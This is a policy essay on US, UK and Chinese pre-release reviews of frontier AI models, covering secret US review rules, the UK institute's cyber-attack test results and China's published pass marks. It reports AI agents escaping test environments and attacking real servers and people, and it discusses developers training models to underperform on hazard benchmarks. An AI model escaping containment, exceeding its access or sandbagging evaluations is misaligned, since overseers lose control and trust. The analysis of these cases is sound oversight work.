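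The order was fast, and Fable 5 was offline nine hours after the first call that Anthropic describes. Officials could not have known that Friday what a comparison with eight other models would show, and a pause of a few days to run it would have been easy to defend. But Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days while the other models stayed on sale. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help from one of them.

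Secrecy achieved much less. Anthropic described the weakness in general terms the same evening, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days later. Withholding details from Anthropic made the weakness harder to fix and protected nobody, because Amazon had already found and reported it.

The shutdown also hurt security. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, and even those on the approved list waited two weeks to get it back. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick first relaxed them for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which suggests that officials worried mainly about who could use the system. They could have exempted trusted defenders on the first day. Classified evidence of a worse danger might still justify what they did, but officials have said nothing in public that shows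 they had any.

### Effects on customers and other developers

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that interrupts harmless coding work more often and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that users complained about restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions. Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover sudden government shutdowns in their AI contracts and to have a substitute model ready.

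Anthropic thinks this could happen again. In the prospectus for its stock market flotation, it warned investors that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to spell out such risks, and the warning does not measure how much harm the June order did.

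At the administration's request, OpenAI at first gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It released the model more widely in July. Wingrove and Metz linked the limited release to the action against Anthropic, but OpenAI might have agreed to the request without that example.

Other claimed effects are still predictions. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the order would have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undercut the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad. Both spoke within days of the shutdown, before anyone could have seen such effects.

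Kessler's testimony to the House committee is firmer evidence of how the export bureau means to use the precedent. Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. Developers therefore have a strong reason to submit their models for review, even if they don't know what standard the reviewers will apply.

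## The unpublished US framework under Executive Order 14409

The voluntary path Kessler had in mind comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. His officials finished the rules for it two months later but have refused to publish them. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience is therefore supposed to follow a procedure it may never have read.

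### The text of section 3

Trump issued the order after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit large numbers of serious software flaws on their own, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a test and design a framework for reviewing models that score high enough on it.

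Section 3(a) requires the agencies to run "a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can tell a company exactly where its model stands or tell it nothing.

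Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The developer can also help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly so that they can better defend critical infrastructure.

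The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as the last month before public release. If a developer hands over its model on 1 March, the partners could get it on 31 March, and the public would get it some time after that, on a date the order doesn't fix. A developer that set aside 30 days for the whole process could badly underestimate how long it takes.

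Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protection is limited because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later. Section 5 also creates no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review lasted 50 days would have no claim under the order.

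Trump called the benchmarking classified but did not use the word for the framework. He didn't tell anyone to publish it either.

### The August briefing

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, and said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

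The next day officials went through the text with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, and other reporters also placed Google there. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that a month later even the companies that attended were essentially relying on memory.

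Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. One source later told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials encouraged developers to submit models close to their release versions. Various officials would take part in each review, with no single office in charge.

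Another reported rule shows why companies would like their own copy of the framework. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thought this seemed to mean the developer's own staff. If so, engineers who use an unreleased model to write code could lose access to it for a month. If the rule is about government employees, it would barely affect the developer. The seven-page text would probably show which employees the rule covers.

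### The information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), it sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for early access, but disclaimed any interest in the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had set up under the same order.

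The following week, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government then handed over 132 pages, sooner than Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, had expected. He described the framework as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September, Protect Democracy and the government told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories, which still included the framework's text.

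The government refused all four on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index that came with the refusal has become one of the better public sources on the programme:

| Withheld record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 |
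| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners they could give a covered model | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The dates in the last row show that officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework's date, around the time that Lutnick restored approved organisations' access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6. The government said the partner names came from confidential customer lists. Developers seem to propose their own customers for officials to approve, though the index doesn't describe the procedure.

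The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework itself do not fit together well. It cites the national security exemption, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the August remark may have been careless. Another ground protects advice and discussion inside government. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records" (Mitchell (2026), *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This is a good argument against the internal-advice ground, but the government also relies on the presidential communications privilege, which is broader and can cover finished documents.

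Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

### The accord of September

While the lawsuit was under way, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it that day under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which is also what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it in *AISN #83*.

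The signatories made promises about their own conduct, so the accord leaves open what the government should disclose about its reviews. Audits could give outside experts some of the evidence they now lack, but only if the companies publish them or let the auditors discuss their findings. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. The framework was still secret a month after the signing, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, also from that autumn, had not made it public by early November.

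### The security case for secrecy

Officials have barely tried to publicly defend keeping the framework unpublished. Mitchell's sources said the reasons given were national security and that the document was still evolving. But officials could make a good argument that critics tend to overlook.

An unreleased covered model is probably among the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. During a review, people outside the developer can use it. Afterwards it goes to partners, and the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A small-town water company is a much easier target than the NSA. Anyone planning a theft would want to know what kind of organisation gets early access, what the access logs record and how long each stage lasts. The Congressional Research Service warned of a related danger,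 that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal systems and attract attackers.

Individually harmless facts can also reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose the framework confirmed that a developer's staff lose access to a model during government review and that partners get it immediately afterwards. A spy who heard engineers at one company complain about losing access to their best coding model could then estimate when to start attacking the partners. Leaks have already revealed some of this, but an adversary can't be sure they are accurate, and an official text would remove that doubt.

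The framework may also be hard to separate from the classified test. If its seven pages explain what makes a model a "national security risk", they may describe the attacks that worry the NSA most and reveal which systems it thinks are weak. Publication would also make the rules harder to change, because companies and campaigners would fight over revisions. Since models' hacking skills are improving every few months, officials might reasonably prefer rules they can rewrite in a week.

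This is a strong case for withholding some passages, but a much weaker one for withholding all seven pages. The government withheld them all, telling Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out anything for release. Yet the 30-day limit, for example, is already in the Federal Register. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

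### Trust and favouritism

The Cato Institute argued for openness mainly on grounds of trust. It said a government evaluation is useful because a second party checks the developer's claims and tells everyone else whether they are true. If outsiders don't know the criteria, the evaluators or the results, they have to take the word of the White House and the company. Cato also asked whether a developer would still be liable for harm if it had made a false safety claim and the government had let the model through.

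Cato's conclusion that a framework raising more questions than it answers is worse than none goes too far, because testers who find a hole in a model's safeguards and get the developer to close it protect people who will never hear about the test. Cato is also judging the framework by public trust, a goal that Trump's order, which is about innovation and security, does not mention. The objection is stronger when a hospital or a bank chooses a model because the government has supposedly checked it, since the buyer does not know whether the testers looked at anything beyond hacking.

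Favouritism is a more concrete worry. Cato wrote that under secret rules, people can suspect that an approved company had friends in the White House and that a blocked company had enemies there. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone knowing. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners in this way. But an honest administration would have trouble proving that it had not, because the evidence that would clear it is in the 46 pages it has withheld.

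The same think tank says the programme is voluntary in name only. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news". If companies feel they can't refuse such requests, the rules are closer to regulation, which agencies normally have to publish.

### The advantage of having read the rules

Large companies may also gain from the secrecy. Three of them commented on the draft, which gave them a chance to object to whatever would have hurt them most. They know roughly what officials want and can plan for it. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. Firms that weren't briefed may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, according to people who spoke to Semafor.

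A small company that was not at the August meeting and is building its first closed frontier model would know from the executive order that it can ask whether the model is covered, but not which office to ask. It might submit a half-trained version in January, then learn that officials prefer models that are nearly ready and lose two months, a mistake OpenAI would not make. The company could ask the White House for a briefing, and a prompt one would remove most of its disadvantage.

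Officials have exempted open-weight models for now, and the framework apparently states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nolan found people disagreeing about whether this helps or hurts the companies that develop them. Fewer regulatory obstacles could help these companies catch up, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". According to Mitchell, officials told the August meeting that they might include open models later, so a developer planning a release for next spring doesn't know which rules will apply.

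The exemption also weakens the charge that the framework favours companies because they are large. Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world and a leading American developer of open-weight models, attended the meeting. Some smaller firms also attended. Those present left with only a vague definition and what they could remember. Many companies with less advanced models will probably never need a review.

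The incumbent advantage seems real but fairly narrow. It mostly hurts developers that are close to the frontier, build closed models and have no regular contact with the White House, and businesses that compete with a trusted partner. For example, if two security firms both sell searches for software flaws, one might get a covered model six weeks early and find 40 serious flaws in its clients' systems, while its rival, using last year's model, finds 10. The rival may lose customers without learning why. Two supporters of the lawsuit come from this wider group of businesses. Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, wrote as a partner in a studio that founds and funds AI start-ups. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, wrote as head of Legion LegalTech, the company that had sued over Fable 5. Nobody has yet measured how much business such firms have lost.

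### What publication would give away

Both sides tend to argue about the framework as a whole. The balance looks different for each kind of information in it.

The definition of a covered model would be of little use to an attacker, since knowing that the government reviews closed, state-of-the-art models doesn't help anyone break into one. A developer could try to escape the definition, for instance by releasing its model's weights, but the companies best able to do that already know about the exemption. The numerical threshold is more sensitive. If a developer knew that the line was 110 tasks out of 200, it could stop improving its model's hacking skills at 109. That might be acceptable, but the developer could also hide some of the model's skills to stay below the line, which would be harmful. If the scheme were truly voluntary, a developer could decline the review and would have little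 reason to cheat. After the Fable 5 order, declining looks riskier, which makes cheating more attractive. Officials could publish the definition in words and keep the number secret.

The general timetable for reviews should be treated separately from the dates for a particular model. A thief could use the news that a certain model will reach partners on 31 March, but would gain very little from a rule that reviews have three stages and take at most 30 days. Knowing the general timetable wouldn't help a developer raise or lower a score either. A developer might submit one version for review and release another, but that is a danger under secret rules too, and a published rule on which changes require a fresh review would make it harder to excuse. The general timetable is probably the most useful item for developers, and among the least harmful to disclose.

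The names of trusted partners are much more sensitive than the criteria for choosing them. A list of 100 organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would give attackers a list of targets and show rival salespeople who developers' customers are. Publishing the criteria would mainly help someone trying to set up a front company that met them, and officials would presumably check more than the paperwork. The government already publishes its criteria for security clearances without publishing who holds one. It could do the same here and add the number of partners by industry, which would let outsiders notice if, say, a political party had been included. Allied governments would also like to know whether they can qualify. That was unclear in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many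 Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test items. If any tasks use unrepaired flaws, publishing them would show criminals how to exploit those flaws. Developers could also game published tasks. If a model solves 120 of the 200 tasks and the threshold is 110, its developer could train it to fail 15 of the tasks it can solve, lowering its score to 105. The model would avoid designation but could still break into almost everything it could before. The critics mostly concede this point. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark, and Cato accepted that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

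Independent evaluators would still like to know what kinds of behaviour the government tests for. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy complained that outside researchers working on this problem cannot tell whether the federal review covers it. The government could answer them with a sentence such as "we test whether agents leave their assigned environment", which would help a cheating developer only slightly. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in about six weeks afterwards, and two independent groups published their own analysis on the same day. A good deal of information about a serious AI security failure can therefore be published fairly soon after it happens.

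Publishing results is most dangerous before a model's release, as it was with the testing centre's reports. A score published then would also reveal to spies that the model exists and roughly how much it is worth stealing. After release, the main remaining risk is that people could work out the threshold from a series of scores. Publishing only broad bands, such as "well below" and "near or above", would make the threshold harder to work out, but would also make it somewhat harder for outside experts to check the reviews. Publication would hardly help a developer game its own review, because officials could already choose to share its score privately. The public, however, currently learns nothing from the framework about any model, including whether it was reviewed.

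## Britain's AI Security Institute: publishing tools and selected results

Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models and publishes some of the results with the models named. It has also given away the software that runs its tests. It does not reveal its full methods, though, and it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### What the institute publishes and what it holds back

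The institute's testing software, Inspect, gives a model tasks, tools and a procedure for using those tools (a "scaffold"), and can have a second model mark the answers. The institute wrote it for its own staff and other testers, and made the code public. A developer who read the code would learn how the tests run, but not which tasks they contain.

The institute also explains its methods in papers and blog posts, including a paper on the simulated networks it uses to test models' hacking skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and some shorter posts cover trends across models. In one comparison featured on its homepage, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use figures like these to estimate how long it has before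 anyone can download a model with a given skill, and the figures reveal nothing about a company's unreleased products.

Developers learn much more about the institute's findings than the public does. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but the public can't tell from that count which models had them or how serious they were.

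In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute explained why it is cautious about what it publishes. It has to protect its tests, developers' commercial secrets, and what it learns about drawing out harmful abilities and removing safeguards. Its estimates of danger also rely on sensitive information about who might do harm and how. Publishing more scores would therefore not show outsiders how officials decide whether a model that solves most of the hardest hacking tasks is dangerous.

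The institute still does not declare models safe, and it sounds no more confident than it did in its first year. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

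### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a typical example of how much the institute will publish about one company's model.

The testers used capture-the-flag puzzles at four levels of difficulty. At the two harder levels, they averaged the results of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

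Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to use many in sequence. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps, from first scouting to full control, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. No model had taken over the whole network before. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

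Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the systems that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the testers drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative, because a failed attempt that reaches step 25 raises it more than one that stops at step 5. Even a 30% success rate would be a problem for a defender who couldn't see the attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

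The institute listed the main limits of its test. The network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started with network access and instructions to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

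So a small firm with old software and no monitoring has good reason to worry about this result, while a bank with a full-time security team learns much less from it. The scores don't measure how often Mythos Preview would refuse a criminal's request, because the testers directed it to attack to see what it could do. They also don't mark the limit of its ability, since it was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens and the institute expected it to improve further with a larger token budget.

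### Later results

The April scores went out of date quickly. Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder reported that Anthropic also supplied this version to its partners. Anyone relying on the April post would have underestimated the capability of the model those partners had.

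| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
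| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. A real improvement is more likely given that the newer version succeeded three times on Cooling Tower, where the older one had no successes.

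After April, the institute built a harder network, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way through. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as twelve. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, and the institute warned that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do.

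In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private company Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. Those close scores don't show the gap on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That is compatible with the British result, since a network can have stronger controls than The Last Ones without being fully hardened. Readers need both sets of results to see how much the model had improved and where it still failed.

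### How openness spreads expert knowledge

The argument for publishing methods is that other experts will reuse them, find mistakes and build better tests. There is good evidence that experts reuse the methods, but weaker evidence that they find mistakes or build better tests.

Shared software is useful because the set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. The institute found, for instance, that a low token limit and a simple scaffold made models look weaker than they were. Two laboratories that write their own software may reach different conclusions about a model because their scaffolds differ. If both use Inspect, they can at least exchange settings and check whether this is the cause.

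In an opinion piece in favour of building on Inspect, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. They do not name the institutes or measure how much testing Inspect supports, and they mention AI laboratories only as part of an industry that might one day adopt it as a standard. Their account therefore leaves unclear how widely laboratories and academics use Inspect.

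Knowledge also spreads through contractors. A security firm designed and built the institute's simulated networks, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* now advertises dozens of ready-made ones to anyone who wants to evaluate AI. A new testing group can buy a network from experienced designers. A developer presumably can too, and a model trained on that network might learn the designers' habits even if the developer never sees the institute's own networks.

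Published results let experts check each other's conclusions. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It then calculated a comparable figure of 4.2 months from results published by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. The agreement is reassuring, although software work is a broader skill than hacking and both estimates depend on a small number of models.

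This check came out well, so it isn't an example of an outsider catching a mistake. The institute did disclose where its estimate might be wrong. It had human timings for just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. An outside group could test the estimate by timing more people on long tasks.

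The clearest case of experts learning from a failure is an accident discovered in late July 2026, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute published its *Incident Report* and a technical report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It described these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), hoping to help others who do similar work.

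The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case, separately analysed the model's behaviour. But the institute's own staff had discovered the failure, and the hope that others will benefit does not show that another laboratory changed its set-up.

Zero Energy is the best candidate for a test that improved because the institute published its work. The institute admitted in April that its networks were too easy to attack, promised harder ones and had results from one by December. It might well have done the same without publishing, because it knew about the weakness before its readers did. Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which the institute could have had in private, may have mattered more than any reader's comments. Showing that publication itself improves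 tests would require a case in which an outsider found a fault in a published task and the tester then changed the task or corrected the scores.

### What the published detail gives away

An attacker gains little from knowing that The Last Ones has 32 steps. The finding about token budgets is more useful, because it suggests that paying for longer attempts will often work. Defenders need to know this too, because if attacks improve with more computing time, companies have a reason to detect and interrupt them early. The institute's main advice was to install updates, control access and keep good logs.

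A developer could use a detailed description of a network to build imitations and train a model on them. It might want a low score to avoid official attention, or a high one if it sells the model to security teams, since a successful simulated attack would help it make sales. Developers have tuned models to other tests, most visibly AI leaderboards. Testing the model on a second network that is kept secret could reveal such tuning, though it is hard to make two networks equally difficult.

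The institute would cut short a test's usefulness if it published all the details as soon as the first model passed. The Last Ones stopped being much of a challenge for the best models within months, but testers were still using a 32-step company network in July for the report on Kimi K3. If open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months, a test that no longer separates the best models can still measure open-weight ones for about half a year.

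### The American request of September 2026

Microsoft signed a voluntary testing agreement with the institute in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), and Google DeepMind has expanded its own agreement. Such agreements depend on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in September, of the US government.

By 9 September Anthropic had withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

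Politico gave a reason on 24 September. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic appeared to have complied, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. If that was the policy, it had not previously kept Anthropic's models from the British testers. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September.

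American officials had a reasonable case for going first. If a model can find unknown flaws in their government's software, they will want to repair those flaws before more people, even trusted allies, have the model. But they could have asked for a head start of a fixed number of days, which would have let the institute plan. No such limit appeared in the press accounts.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper stories. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the real interruption was longer, probably a month or more.

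### What a voluntary reviewer can afford to publish

A developer that can decline a review will compare what it gains from the review with what publication might cost. Suppose a review saves a company £5 million in repairs after release. Publishing an ordinary result costs it £1 million in lost sales, and a terrible one £20 million. If *p* is the chance of a terrible result, the company's expected loss from publication is (1 − *p*) × £1 million + *p* × £20 million. It should accept the review only if that loss is less than £5 million, so *p* must be below about 21%. A reviewer that always published everything would therefore lose the companies with the most to hide, whose models it most needs to test.

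The institute can keep those companies cooperating by giving them the worst findings privately and publishing once the problems are fixed, or by publishing only trends. It also has some leverage, because a refusal is embarrassing if people hear about it. The news about Mythos 5.1 spread within days, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. A regular public list of the models the institute had and had not tested would make refusing harder without revealing anything about how a model works.

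Some of the results the institute has published are unflattering to developers. It named Mythos 5 as the model behind the worst behaviour in its July accident, and less than two months after the American reversal it published the Zero Energy results for OpenAI's models. Neither is a perfect test of its independence. Anthropic had itself examined the accident, and OpenAI might be content for people to read that its model is outstanding at hacking and that the safeguards were off at the time. A finding that the public version of a model was easy to misuse would put more strain on the institute's relationship with the developer.

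Caution about publishing also protects the institute's access to models less than one might expect. The American request was reportedly made to protect American systems, not because of anything the institute had published, so a more discreet institute would probably have lost access to Mythos 5.1 as well. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models sold in Britain, which would reduce its need to keep developers happy. But if the United States ordered a developer not to share a model, the developer would still have to choose between breaking one country's rules and staying out of the other's market.

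## China's review of generative AI: published pass marks and unpublished results

China's review is compulsory, so a company cannot withhold its model from testers the way Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in Britain. China has also published the scores a model needs to pass, whereas the US government classifies its threshold. However, the Chinese review mainly checks whether a service produces text or images that the government forbids, especially about politics. American and British testers mostly study whether a model can break into a company network or help someone build a weapon, which the Chinese review is not designed to measure. China's review can therefore help show what published pass marks do for developers, but it is not a reliable way to judge how dangerous Chinese models are.

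### Who must file, and what they hand over

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the review. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The rules define neither phrase. In practice, the rules cover every AI service open to the public, including foreign ones (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*).

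China has two filings. One is for algorithms, including those that recommend videos or rank search results, and companies complete it entirely online. It had 5,822 entries by November 2025. The other is for large generative models and is much more demanding, so the 5,822 figure is not a count of approved large models.

For a large model, the company submits its documents online, and the regulator's local office then holds consultations and tests the model, sometimes over several rounds. NBC Chicago, relaying a 2024 Financial Times report, also said that local officials do the testing. The national administration runs the filing system and publishes the approved entries. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the local stage, although developers would want written rules for that stage most.

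The company has to identify its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm. It also has to describe its data sources, the model's design and the product, and submit its own safety assessment. For a large model, it also submits the user agreement, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model.

The process can take months, as it did for one company that failed its first attempt. Outsiders cannot calculate an average time because the public entries do not give the date of application.

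A company that launches without a filing number risks fines and the removal of its service. Some app stores already ask for the number, and in November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Approval can also bring in money, as Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

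### The published pass marks

Two documents set the pass marks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) came first, following a draft of October 2023. It was written by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The document's successor is a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

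Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harming the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

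The company builds its own banks of test questions and draws random samples from them. These are the figures in the 2025 standard:

| What the company checks | Minimum size of its question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% free of every risk, by either method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
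| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | Does not apply | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of all data by software | 96% and 98% acceptable |

The 2024 document had the same pass marks but specified three samples of 1,000 answers, because it listed keyword searches and classification software as separate checks.

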